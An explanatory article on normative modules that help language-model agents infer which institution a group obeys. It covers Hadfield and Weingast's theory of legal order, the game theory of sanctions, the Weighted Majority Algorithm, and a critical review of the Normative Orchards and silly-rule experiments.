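# Normative Modules: how language-model agents can learn which institution a group obeys

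## Why would an AI agent need to know which institution a group obeys?

A normative module is a part of an AI agent that works out whose rules a group follows and then guides the agent's behaviour by them. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues proposed the design in *Normative Modules* (May 2024) for generative agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) produces the plans, speech and actions. Such an agent may encounter several sources of rules for a group's members, and the module is meant to determine which of these sources, if any, the group actually follows.

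An agent needs to know this because most human tasks involve norms. A norm here is a group's shared classification of a behaviour as acceptable or punishable, backed by sanctions. Sanctions are any penalties people impose for a behaviour, from a critical remark to exclusion from the group. For example, drivers are expected to let others merge on the highway, and blunt criticism of a colleague's work is acceptable in some workplaces but punishable in others. An agent can drive or write reports well and still break these norms.

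### How a group can keep order without police

The module is based on a theory of law that the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. Hadfield also helped design the module. Most economists had treated law as rules that a government enforces. Hadfield and Weingast wanted a theory that also covered medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and modern international trade, where people seem to have kept legal order without central enforcement.

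The account begins with self-interested group members, who have no inborn wish to obey but avoid whatever others reliably punish. Since there are no police, ordinary members have to do the punishing, even though it is a burden to them. A customer who boycotts a dishonest baker, for example, has to walk further for bread. Often the punisher is someone the behaviour did not harm, which researchers call third-party punishment.

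Members therefore need a reason to take on the burden of punishing, and they need to agree on what to punish, because disapproval deters very little when members disapprove of different things. A classification institution provides this agreement. It sorts behaviours into punishable and not punishable, and everyone knows the classification and knows that everyone else knows it. A group has a normative social order when most members follow a shared classification and punish those who do not, and this state is stable.

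In *What is Law?* (2011), a draft of the later article, Hadfield and Weingast modeled the idea with two buyers and one seller. Each buyer pays a price P in advance. The seller can sometimes save a cost c by delivering something the buyer regards as a breach of contract. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit next period. If only the cheated buyer boycotts, the seller loses δ(P − c), which deters cheating only if c is below δP/(1 + δ). If both buyers boycott, the loss doubles and the threshold rises to 2δP/(1 + 2δ). With a price of 100 and δ at 0.9, the thresholds are about 47 and 64. A seller who can save 55 by cheating is therefore deterred only if both buyers boycott, so the cheated buyer needs help from the other buyer, who has lost nothing.

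Even a willing second buyer would not know when to help, because the contract does not cover everything and each buyer judges breaches by private standards that others cannot easily reproduce. The seller has the same difficulty, since he cannot reliably meet a standard he cannot predict. A third party that publicly judges whether deliveries breach the contract, such as a merchants' guild or village elders, gives both buyers and the seller a common judgment to predict, even if it has no power to enforce it.

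Hadfield and Weingast show that one shared source can sustain such an order, but they explicitly leave for later work the question of which source a given group will settle on. A newcomer has to find out by observing the group.

### Why people bear the cost of punishing

Nobody has settled why people punish on behalf of others. One explanation is that humans have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers. Another is that punishing is itself a norm, so people who fail to punish are punished too. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people punish to show that they still support the order, because when one member ignores a violation, the others conclude that collective punishment has broken down.

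Each explanation has a weak point. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, object that theories which start from a built-in preference for fairness or compliance don't explain where that preference comes from. The same objection applies to a built-in taste for punishing. The second explanation only shifts the problem to the people who must punish those who failed to punish. Hadfield and Weingast's own signalling account works with two buyers, where a single failure to boycott ruins the threat, but in a town of ten thousand, the others learn much less from one person's failure to take part.

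Field evidence is mixed on how much third parties punish. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023) describes two studies. In 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner found that third parties often played important roles, mainly in restoring relationships. Singh and Garfield examined 444 transgressions among the Mentawai of Indonesia and found no evidence of third-party punishment. Victims were more likely to demand the penalty, and outsiders often mediated. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) cites research showing that among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, the community punishes cowardice and desertion in war. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) notes "considerable disagreement" over whether people outside Western societies and laboratory games punish altruistically.

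The theory can accommodate part of the Mentawai finding. If bystanders tolerate a victim's retaliation only when the shared classification supports it, who suffers still depends on the classification. But this defence needs separate evidence in each case, and it somewhat stretches the meaning of punishment. The claim about coordination has stronger support. *Punishment* (2019), a research review, reports that in recent experiments punishment increased cooperation more when participants had to agree on whom to punish.

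An agent's designers don't need to settle why group members punish. Sarkar and colleagues call this a fundamental puzzle and set it aside because coordinated punishment makes cooperation much easier to achieve, however it arose. An agent joining a group needs to predict what the members will punish, and it can often do so without knowing their motives.

### From custom to chiefs and courts

A classification institution can be an identifiable authority, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, or it can be custom, with no building or name. For example, no one tells drivers to honk at someone who refuses to let others merge, but in a place with that norm, everyone could tell a visitor about it. The only way to learn such a custom is to watch people or ask them.

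Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, sketches how groups came to need identifiable institutions. In the smallest societies, talk around the fire settled into a pattern that members could predict. As groups grew, their members specialised, moved into new surroundings and took in newcomers, which produced behaviour that custom did not clearly cover. In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025), she describes a group that condemns anyone who sits under a tree while others work. A bow maker in this group develops new techniques and now spends the day supervising apprentices, which could count as idleness or as a new kind of work. Custom might settle the matter in time, but until it does, some members will punish him and others will not, and the group loses the coordination that made punishment effective. A body of elders can rule on the matter without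 waiting for custom to settle it.

This is a reconstruction. In a *Community Perspective* interview for AI2050, a research programme that funds her work, Hadfield acknowledges that little is known about the earliest normative systems.

An institution without force of its own has to earn the support of the people who will do the punishing. Hadfield and Weingast derive from this a list of "legal attributes":

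- Generality: members can work out from past rulings how the institution would treat a case that has not yet come up.
- Stability: today's classifications are a fair guide to next year's, so that punishing now protects a rule that will still be there.
- Clarity: each case has one right answer. Otherwise a member who fails to punish may only have read the rule differently, and the others cannot tell what the failure means.
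- Impersonality: the result does not depend on who applies the reasoning.
- Openness: people can bring their own circumstances before the institution, which gives them grounds to expect that it will protect them often enough to be worth supporting.

Legal philosophers had long listed similar qualities as marks of the rule of law. The model derives them in a new way, as what an institution needs to get self-interested people to join a boycott when none of them cares about fairness. This doesn't guarantee justice for everyone, because the institution has to satisfy only the people whose help it needs. If two nobles can together deter the seller, the order can be stable while ignoring every wrong done to a peasant.

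Some direct evidence suggests that procedure affects support. Hadfield, working with an anthropologist and a primatologist, asked Turkana respondents to imagine that the elders had ordered a man who stole a goat to hand over three goats, and asked whether they would help the person entitled to the goats get them. She told AI2050 that people felt much less obligation to help if the elders had skipped the required step of announcing their meeting in all the villages. The team was still analysing the data at the time, and people may act differently in a real case. Hadfield and her co-workers have since reported that the elders can rule on new situations but have little or no power to change long-standing custom. Elders' rulings and custom can thus govern different matters in the same group at the same time.

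### Announcing a rule does not make it binding

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new worker's first day at a care home. The worker has to learn unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when and how people may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks.

Suppose instead that many of the stated rules conflict. Under the staff handbook, residents book the television on a sheet by the door. The manager says to ask the nurse on duty. The carer who has worked there longest says that whoever sat down first decides. During the first week, a resident changes the channel without using the sheet, and no one objects. Then a colleague changes it with the nurse's permission while two residents are watching. The other carers mutter, and one tells her off.

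The new worker can now reasonably guess which institution the staff obey about the television. The handbook carries the employer's name and the manager can dismiss people, but the staff enforce the old carer's version of the rule. Her version is therefore the authoritative institution, meaning the one on which the group bases its behaviour and sanctions. The same staff may follow the handbook exactly on medication. In her 2025 talk, Hadfield said this kind of authority requires only that it be common knowledge in the group that everyone else will look to that source when deciding what to punish.

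Knowing the source of the rules helps the worker because they can be hard to learn one at a time from punishments. A well-ordered group has few punishments to see, since deterrence makes violations rare and people often sanction in private. Sarkar and colleagues point to this scarcity as a weakness of earlier systems in which agents learned norms purely from watching public sanctions. The sanctions that do occur can also be hard to read. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading the Room* that people tend to punish with silence, avoidance or withdrawal of help, none of which shows the offender which rule she broke. A worker who has identified the right carer can ask her about things no one has yet done wrong, and will hear when a rule changes. She still has to watch the others, because the carer's authority lasts only as long as they act on it.

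### Normative competence

This worker is using what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to read a group's norms, institutions and sanctions and adjust one's behaviour to them. This differs from knowing a list of norms. In the 2025 talk, her test case is a person dropped into any human community, at any time in history, who could work out what was acceptable there from how people behaved.

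The definition has changed slightly over the years. Sarkar and colleagues' 2024 version includes both the capacity and the incentive to comply with a group's norms and to take part in punishing others. Wynn and colleagues stress that the agent must work out which norms a community enforces from interaction alone, without relying on what it learned in training. The 2024 version is stricter about motive, because an agent that understood a group's norms perfectly but used that knowledge to cheat would not meet it.

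Earlier researchers mostly approached the problem as designers. They chose the norms, or rewarded agents for punishing particular acts, and trained a whole population to comply and enforce. Sarkar and colleagues instead place a new agent in an existing group that has its own institutions and habits of punishment, and the agent must learn how the group works. They regard this as the more general problem, and it fits Hadfield's view that no designer can specify the right values in advance.

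Current language models do not reliably have this ability. Li and colleagues placed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in simulated communities with 50 deliberately arbitrary norms. Each model, as a newcomer, had 200 steps to watch the others, act, and see who was publicly sanctioned. In new situations afterwards, the best model finished its task without violating any norms 55.3% of the time. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned. Human newcomers learn a good deal that way, without having to be sanctioned themselves.

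NormGym's communities have no chief or handbook, so newcomers can learn only from behaviour and sanctions. Sarkar and colleagues gave their communities institutions that announce classifications. They treated the choice among these institutions as a game theory problem in which many patterns of punishment could sustain cooperation, and the newcomer has to find the one its group has settled on.

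## How does the module find the authoritative institution?

The agent has to learn from experience which institution a particular group follows, because the game-theoretic model behind the module can't determine this. The agent learns by tracking how well each institution predicts what the group will criticise.

### Turning a dilemma into a coordination problem

Sarkar and colleagues start from a game in which each player has a strategy, a plan that names an action for every situation the game can reach. One combination of strategies, s\*, gives the group its highest total payoff. A player faces a cooperation dilemma if switching to another strategy d would raise that player's own payoff while everyone else keeps to s\*. Definition 1 in the paper writes this as u(d, s\*) > u(s\*), where u is the player's payoff. For example, if a player gets 0.6 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting, the group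 has a dilemma.

Repeating the game can remove the temptation to defect. Suppose that after any defection, cooperation ends for good and everyone earns 0.2 a round. A defector then gains 0.2 once but loses 0.4 in every later round. Defecting therefore leaves a player worse off if they value a payoff next round at more than a third of the same payoff now.

Many other threats would work too, such as a ten-round boycott. The folk theorem, a classic result, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any cooperative outcome with such threats. But the players have to settle on the same equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

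To study that choice, the paper puts punishment in a separate sanction game, which the players play alongside the main game. In the sanction game, each player picks a classification of behaviour as cooperative or non-cooperative. A player who classifies someone's action as non-cooperative can penalise that person. Each player's final payoff is u′ = u − v, where u is the payoff from the main game and v is what the player loses in the sanction game.

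Suppose three neighbours each reduce a defector's payoff by 0.1. The total sanction of 0.3 lowers the payoff from defecting to 0.5, so cooperating, which yields 0.6, is now better. If one neighbour uses a different classification and does not punish the defector, defecting yields 0.6, the same as cooperating, and the sanctions no longer deter it. If all three punish cooperators by mistake, cooperating yields only 0.3 and the dilemma is worse than it was without sanctions.

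Sanctions can also start small and grow. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) works through a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the paper's version, the jail term for betrayal rises with a suspect's past violations, which can eventually reverse the incentive to betray. This requires the group to remember who has done what.

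In Definition 2, sanctions resolve a cooperation dilemma if they make a tempting strategy worse than cooperating. As printed, the formula requires this of only one tempting strategy. Imagine a market where stealing and using false weights each pay 0.8, and traders punish only stealing. The market satisfies Definition 2, although false weights still pay better than honesty. The paper's prose suggests a stronger condition, that no departure from s\* should pay more than s\* once sanctions count. (The printed formulas for both definitions also repeat the player's own index where they need the index for the other players.)

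### How a declaration coordinates punishment

The sanction game also has an equilibrium selection problem. If the players keep punishing each other indefinitely, the folk theorem applies again, and infinitely many patterns of punishment are stable. Punishment gives the group a way to make people cooperate, but the group still has to agree on what to punish.

An institution can settle this by announcing a classification. Sarkar and colleagues model the announcement as the signal in a correlated equilibrium, a concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In a correlated equilibrium, players choose their actions by a signal, and none of them gains by ignoring it if the others follow it. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red has no reason to drive on, because the cross traffic has green and will be moving. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) compares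 a correlated equilibrium to a coordinating device that everyone trusts, and notes that players can earn more this way than by choosing independently.

Equation 1 applies the idea to punishment. It requires that, when everyone else follows the institution, a member does better on average by punishing according to the institution's classification than according to any other. Definition 3 calls any setting with at least one such institution a "classification institution environment".

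Equation 1 has a sign problem. The paper introduces v as a cost and subtracts it from the payoff, but the equation requires that cost to be higher for members who follow the institution. The equation makes sense only if v is a payoff there or if the inequality is reversed.

Equation 1 is also weaker than the usual definition of a correlated equilibrium, which requires that following the signal be best after each signal. Equation 1 only compares averages over all signals. That is closer to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) defines as one where no player expects to gain by committing to one fixed action instead of following the signal. The difference matters if a chief names apples on some days and bananas on others, because following him could be worthwhile on average and still be a mistake on banana days. If he always names the same fruit,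 the two conditions are equivalent.

Both faults are easy to repair, but explaining why Equation 1 should hold at all is harder. It requires that a member who saves effort by keeping quiet also loses something. Whether the member does depends on why people punish on others' behalf, a question Sarkar and colleagues set aside.

Even with these repairs, the mathematics doesn't determine which institution a newcomer should follow. Suppose one chieftain tells the group to harvest apples and another tells it to harvest bananas. If everyone punishes by the first declaration, a member who punishes by the second only makes enemies, and vice versa. Either declaration could therefore support a correlated equilibrium. Wynn and colleagues make the more general point that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule.

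### Inside the module

The designers give the agent a name, a description of its community and the goal of maximising its rewards. In each round, the language model proposes candidate actions from those the environment allows. In the paper's fruit-harvesting environment, the allowed actions include picking a particular fruit and talking to other agents. Sanctions are spoken criticism that agents use to punish each other.

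The agent receives its observations in ordinary language and stores them in memory. These observations include what the institutions declare, what the other agents do, and who criticises whom.

For each candidate action, the agent then asks the language model what the paper calls normative queries, including whether the community would criticise the action and whether a given institution would. Answering them takes some interpretation, since the model has to infer, for instance, that a chieftain who urges everyone to pick apples would disapprove of picking bananas.

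A separate learning algorithm gives each institution a weight and lowers that weight when the institution's classifications don't match the community's. The agent then chooses among the candidate actions, taking into account the sanctions it expects for each.

In this arrangement, the language model interprets what people say and a simple formula keeps the record. This division makes sense given earlier research, cited by Sarkar and colleagues, in which language models struggled to refine their beliefs from patterns they had observed.

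### Keeping score of the chieftains

The formula is the Weighted Majority Algorithm, from Littlestone and Warmuth's 1992 paper of the same name. It is designed for a learner who has several sources of predictions and believes one is good, but doesn't know which. Each question has a yes-or-no answer. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the learner adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. Once the right answer is known, the learner multiplies the weight of each source that was wrong by a penalty factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 would eliminate a source after one mistake. With a higher factor, a good source that sometimes errs can recover.

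Suppose one chieftain names apples, another bananas and a third plums. The group accepts only apples, and a wrong prediction halves a chieftain's weight. The agent wants to know whether the group will criticise someone for picking apples. The apple chieftain's declaration implies that it won't, while the other two imply that it will.

| Mistakes by each wrong chieftain | Weight behind "no criticism" | Weight behind "criticism" | The agent's prediction |
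|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Criticism (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 | ¼ + ¼ = ½ | No criticism (right) |

The two wrong chieftains outvote the right one at first, but after two mistakes each they have lost their majority. The agent learns only from cases on which the institutions disagree. If someone picks an orange and the group objects, for example, all three chieftains predicted that correctly, so their relative standing stays the same.

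Littlestone and Warmuth proved a limit on how often such a learner can be wrong. With n sources, the best of which makes m mistakes, and a penalty factor β above 0, the learner makes at most

(log n + m log(1/β)) / log(2/(1 + β))

mistakes. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, a set of lecture notes, works out the version that halves weights, where the limit is about 2.41(m + log₂ n). For three chieftains, one of them faultless, that means at most three mistakes.

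Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of the total weight supported the wrong answer, so halving that weight removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at 3, so after four mistakes it would be at most 3 × (¾)⁴, or about 0.95. But the faultless chieftain alone still has a weight of 1, so the agent can't make a fourth mistake.

The limit grows slowly with the number of institutions. With a hundred chieftains, one of them faultless, the agent would make at most 16 mistakes. The result holds for any sequence of events.

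The limit on mistakes assumes that the agent learns the right answer every time, which is a strong assumption where sanctions are rare and hard to read. In the module, the language model's answers about the community affect the weights, so a misreading of the group can penalise the right chieftain. One such error raises the limit for three chieftains from three mistakes to six.

The paper doesn't specify the penalty factor or exactly when the weights change. Littlestone and Warmuth's limit holds whether the learner updates the weights after every observation or only after its own mistakes, but the choice matters if the group changes its leader. Suppose the agent has watched ten people pick apples without criticism and has halved the other two chieftains' weights each time. If the group then switches to the banana chieftain, the agent makes eleven wrong predictions about banana-picking before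 it adjusts. If it had updated only after its own mistakes, it would make at most three. Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a variant for changing conditions, which stops reducing a weight once it is a small enough share of the total.

A more serious omission is how the module handles groups with only one institution. A single source of predictions always has the majority, however small its weight. The algorithm as Littlestone and Warmuth describe it could therefore never lead an agent to ignore a lone chieftain whom everyone else ignores, although one of the paper's two experiments requires this. The agent must have another prediction to compare with the institution's, perhaps the language model's direct answer about the community, but the paper does not explain how the agent combines the two.

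Once the agent has weights, it can estimate the penalty for each action. A simple way is to treat the share of weight behind "criticism" as the chance of being criticised. Suppose picking apples gives a reward of 0.6, picking bananas gives 0.7, and criticism subtracts 0.3. With equal weights, the chance of criticism is two thirds for either fruit, so the agent picks bananas for the higher reward. After the wrong chieftains have made two mistakes each, the chance is one third for apples and five sixths for bananas. The expected reward is now 0.5 for apples and 0.45 for bananas, so the agent switches to apples.

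A high weight shows that an institution's classifications match what the group punishes, but not that the group is following the institution. A chieftain who announced whatever the group was already harvesting would also earn a high weight, and the agent would discover the difference only when he announced something new and the group ignored him. Sarkar and colleagues write that Equation 1 holds once the algorithm favours the coordinating institution. But the equation concerns what members would gain by punishing differently, which the weights do not measure.

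### Why not learn from sanctions alone?

An agent could skip the institutions and learn directly from what the group punishes. The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) do this. Each agent uses a public record of every sanction to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a behaviour. The agent gets a small bonus for punishing what the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

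The researchers tested these agents in a game where berries of three colours grow faster the more one colour dominates. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Weak early habits of punishment grew into firm norms, in what the researchers call a bandwagon effect. The agents earned more on average than agents without the classifier, but some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

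The results partly support Sarkar and colleagues' objection that an agent may see too few sanctions to learn from. In a second game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the full public record. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier received no new examples of it and stopped predicting that the group would disapprove.

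*Altared Environments*, a related workshop paper, put an "altar" showing the approved colour in the middle of a similar berry game. Agents with the altar earned more than agents who had to discover the same rule through rewards for punishing correctly. They also kept punishing agents who planted nothing, while the agents without an altar largely stopped. But there was only one altar, and the game rewarded agents for enforcing its rule, so they never had to work out whether the altar had authority.

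Scarce sanctions also matter less if the agent can learn from obedience. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, designed agents that assume the others share a set of rules and mostly follow them. When such an agent sees someone pass up ripe apples on another's land, it raises its estimate that a rule forbids taking them, even though no one has punished anybody. These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. However, they can only consider the kinds of rules their designers specified in advance, and without an institution to consult, they cannot learn a rule until they have seen others act on it.

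## Does a normative module help agents learn a group's norms?

In 2024, Sarkar and colleagues found that agents with their normative module fitted into small simulated communities much better than agents without it. However, an agent that copied its neighbours would have done at least as well, so the experiments don't show that the module identified the institution the group obeyed. In 2026, Wynn and colleagues tested four other normative modules and found that the modules copied members' personal habits as well as the rules the group enforced.

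### Fruit, chieftains and critics

Sarkar and colleagues tested their module in Normative Orchards, a game set in a farming community called Skymeadow. Members can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The members then talk, and each harvests a fruit.

The researchers fixed the background agents' behaviour in advance, then added a newcomer, the only agent that learns. All the agents ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models. The researchers told the agents that the community does better if everyone harvests the same crop, and told the newcomer on arrival to "be a good citizen". They ran each setting three times and recorded what the newcomer harvested once its behaviour had settled, which took four to eight steps.

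In one experiment, the group ignores its only chieftain. The chieftain calls for apples, while the background agents all pick some other fruit and criticise anyone who picks apples. With five background agents, the newcomer with the module almost never picked apples. With only one background agent, it wrongly followed the chieftain, and did so more often when there were more kinds of fruit to choose from. A baseline newcomer without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples even when nobody else did and the others criticised it.

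Sarkar and colleagues consider the mistake in the smallest group reasonable, because the community then consists only of the newcomer, the chieftain and one established member. But that member ignored the chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed him, so all the available evidence suggested that the chieftain had no authority.

The other experiment has several chieftains, and the background agents all follow the one who calls for apples. The newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every setting. The baseline often failed to settle on apples, especially when few agents were present to criticise it.

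The baseline's failures are surprising because the criticism could be explicit. In one example from the paper, a speaker is "extremely disappointed in your continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance". A newcomer who hears this hardly needs to infer whom the group obeys. The module may have helped mainly by making GPT-4 attend to what the others had already told it.

### Copying would have worked too

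A newcomer that ignored both the chieftains and the criticism, and picked whatever most of the others had picked in the previous step, would choose the right fruit in both experiments from the second step on. It would do so even with a single background agent, where the module failed. The harvests therefore don't show whether an agent has learned whose announcements matter or only knows what its neighbours pick.

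The difference would show if the chieftain switched from apples to plums. An agent that had identified him as the authority would pick plums at once, while a copier would pick apples for one more step. The game would allow this test, since the chieftains make an announcement at every step, but the paper doesn't report running it. It also doesn't report the weights the module gave each chieftain, which would be more direct evidence of what the agent had learned.

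The experiments also don't show which part of the module improved the newcomer's choices, because Sarkar and colleagues compared the whole module only with no module. Asking the language model whether the community would criticise an action might have been enough on its own.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that behaviour alone cannot identify a norm, since agents may behave alike because they share expectations, because it benefits them, or because they imitate each other. The researchers list the 2024 Normative Modules paper among studies that treat matching behaviour as evidence of a norm.

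In simulations, language-model agents repeatedly chose how much of ten units to pay into a shared fund. Privately asking them what payment was typical and what was acceptable raised average payments by about 0.6 to 1.4 units in all four model families. By the last rounds, the agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable.

The objection applies only partly to the orchard. Sarkar and colleagues built the group's norm into the background agents, so they didn't have to infer from behaviour that the group had one. But they did have to infer what the newcomer had learned, and harvests alone don't show that. If questions about expectations can change what agents do, the module's questions about criticism may have changed the newcomer's behaviour even if the weights had no effect.

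### What the harvests did not measure

Sarkar and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 paper that coordinated sanctioning leads to higher average welfare. However, they did not model the benefit of a common crop. They suggest that readers imagine one, such as a better price for a community that specialises in a single fruit. They measured how often the newcomer picked the same fruit as the group, and assumed the gain in welfare.

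The missing payoffs also make the game different from the paper's theory, which concerns players who can gain by defecting. The paper describes no such gain in the orchard, where a newcomer that wants to be a good citizen has no evident reason to pick a different fruit from everyone else. The results therefore don't show whether the module would keep an agent compliant when it could gain by breaking the norm. Sarkar and colleagues name the lack of detail about payoffs and incentives as a key limitation.

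The paper also says that agents with the module identify the authoritative institution "more rapidly". But its reported results cover only behaviour that had already settled, so they don't show how fast agents learned with or without the module.

The experiments also leave out enforcement. Sarkar and colleagues' definition of normative competence includes taking part in punishing others, but they scored only what the newcomer harvested. Such a score can miss problems with enforcement, as a log in the paper's appendix shows. In the log, Chieftain Ophilia keeps calling for apples, but four agents pick almost nothing but bananas. After a step in which all four picked bananas, an agent named Alice complains that many people are rushing to harvest apples. When Anthony later does pick apples, twice, the others repeat their general complaint almost word for word, and nobody criticises him by name.

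The log is written from Alice's viewpoint. She picks bananas like the rest of the group, but her criticism has little to do with what anyone has done. A measure based only on harvests would give her a perfect score. This is only one log, so it can't show how common the problem was.

### Why researchers test agents on silly rules

To show that an agent learned a norm from a group, researchers have to rule out that it already knew the norm from training. Wynn and colleagues do this with "silly rules". *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines a silly rule as one that brings no direct material benefit to others when someone follows it. A speed limit is an important rule in the paper's terms, because other people are safer when a driver obeys it. A dress code is a silly rule, even though people may care about it deeply and punish those who break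 it.

The main example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

The Awá mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, which is good evidence that their usual way of making arrows, with dark feathers, is a norm. If nobody had minded his arrows, the dark feathers might have been only a common habit. An observer who watched only the men who conform could not tell whether they were following a norm or a habit. An AI system learning to make arrows might sensibly drop the steps that don't help an arrow fly, and so break the norm.

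Silly rules may be useful to a group. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, groups of 100 agents depended on bystanders to punish violations, and members could leave if they thought too few others would do so. When silly rules were a small enough burden, groups with many of them were more likely to survive when members underestimated how many others would still punish, because the extra rules gave members more chances to see that enforcement still worked. When enforcement did collapse, these groups also broke up sooner, so members spent less time in a group that no longer protected them. When silly rules were a heavy burden, groups with many of them collapsed quickly.

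*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) found that a silly rule also made agents better at enforcing the important rules. The agents learned to enforce rules by trial and error, and the silly rule gave them extra practice.

Silly rules have a simpler advantage for testing language models. A model is very unlikely to have learned in training that a particular group says "plok" instead of "therefore". If it starts to say "plok", it almost certainly learned that from the group.

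### Four modules that infer the norm directly

Wynn and colleagues used 48 such norms in a debate game. A newcomer and two background agents answer hard multiple-choice questions, and the newcomer does better when it can read the others' reasoning. The background agents share it only if the newcomer's message follows the group's norm, such as including a smiley or starting with the invented word "gramblix". Otherwise they reply "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually moves from watching the others to taking part.

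A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norms. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, far fewer than a newcomer that had access to the others whether or not it followed a norm. Even a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, largely failed to follow the norms with memory alone.

The researchers then added normative modules, which rewrite the newcomer's message before it goes to the group. They tried four designs:

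| Module | How it works | Does it learn from rejected messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to resemble the group's past messages | No |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to fit | No |
| Contrastive | Compares the group's messages with the newcomer's rejected ones to describe the norm, then rewrites the message | Yes |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it, then rewrites the message | Yes |

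These modules infer the norm directly from what members write and whom they answer. None of them chooses among institutions, and the debate group has no chieftains. The study therefore doesn't replicate the 2024 design, although both papers use the name "normative module".

The modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, with an average norm-following rate of 0.614, meaning that about 61% of messages followed the norm. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the language model inside it, scoring 0.059 with Qwen3 8B, 0.119 with GPT-5 Nano and 0.633 with Gemma 4 31B. More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little. Giving the Theory of Mind module a further layer of beliefs about beliefs raised its rate on six norms only from 20.0% to 21.1%, and increased the model calls per update from five to seven.

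Direct Edit's lead casts doubt on norm-following as a measure of normative competence, because this module works without inferring what the norm is. With Qwen3 8B, it followed the norm of starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the almost identical norm of starting with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. An agent that understood the idea of a required opening word should do about equally well on both.

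Some failures may have occurred in carrying out a norm rather than in learning it. The modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, about 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. For example, a model can learn that the word "true" must appear exactly twice and still use it the wrong number of times.

The instructions also make the modules hard to compare with the memory-only newcomer. That newcomer's instructions tell it to re-establish dialogue if the others won't engage, but they don't mention a norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind instructions say that a hidden norm exists and suggest looking for features such as symbols and formatting, which may account for part of those modules' advantage. But the Contrastive module's editing instructions forbid special characters, although many of the norms require a symbol or an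 emoji. This may explain some of the norms on which that module scored zero.

### Habits copied along with the rules

In a further test, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits that the group did not enforce. For example, the group's norm might be to include a smiley, while one member also writes in lower case. The newcomer needs only the smiley to gain access, so copying the lower case counts as over-imitation.

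Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also tended to over-imitate more. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take rejections into account, copied them somewhat less.

The modules' descriptions of the norm show the same confusion. When the norm was to include a lightning bolt, a Theory of Mind module's description required every message to have the bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". When the norm was to include a star, a Contrastive module's description left out the star and listed only "velmish".

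Direct Edit's instructions are to match the "communication patterns" in past conversations, with no mention of enforcement, so copying everything is a fair reading of them. Over-imitation is therefore less informative for Direct Edit than for the Contrastive module, whose instructions define a norm as something that leads to exclusion if an agent doesn't follow it.

Children over-imitate too, often because they think a pointless action is a norm. But Wynn and colleagues cite research showing that children copy less when copying has a downside. They tested whether language models do the same by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the background agents habits that use up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit.

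Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than 50% in every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying despite the drawbacks. This is plausible, but they infer it from the fall in scores. Long sonnets may also have lowered the scores by making the norm harder to spot in the others' messages.

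A newcomer could find out whether a habit matters by leaving it out once and seeing whether the others still answer. A newcomer with a normative module can't plan this test, because a fixed schedule sets when it watches and when it takes part. Wynn and colleagues leave a more flexible strategy to future work.

Stronger models may be more selective. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. But it had already mastered these norms, and it could see every violation marked immediately, which is much clearer evidence than silence.

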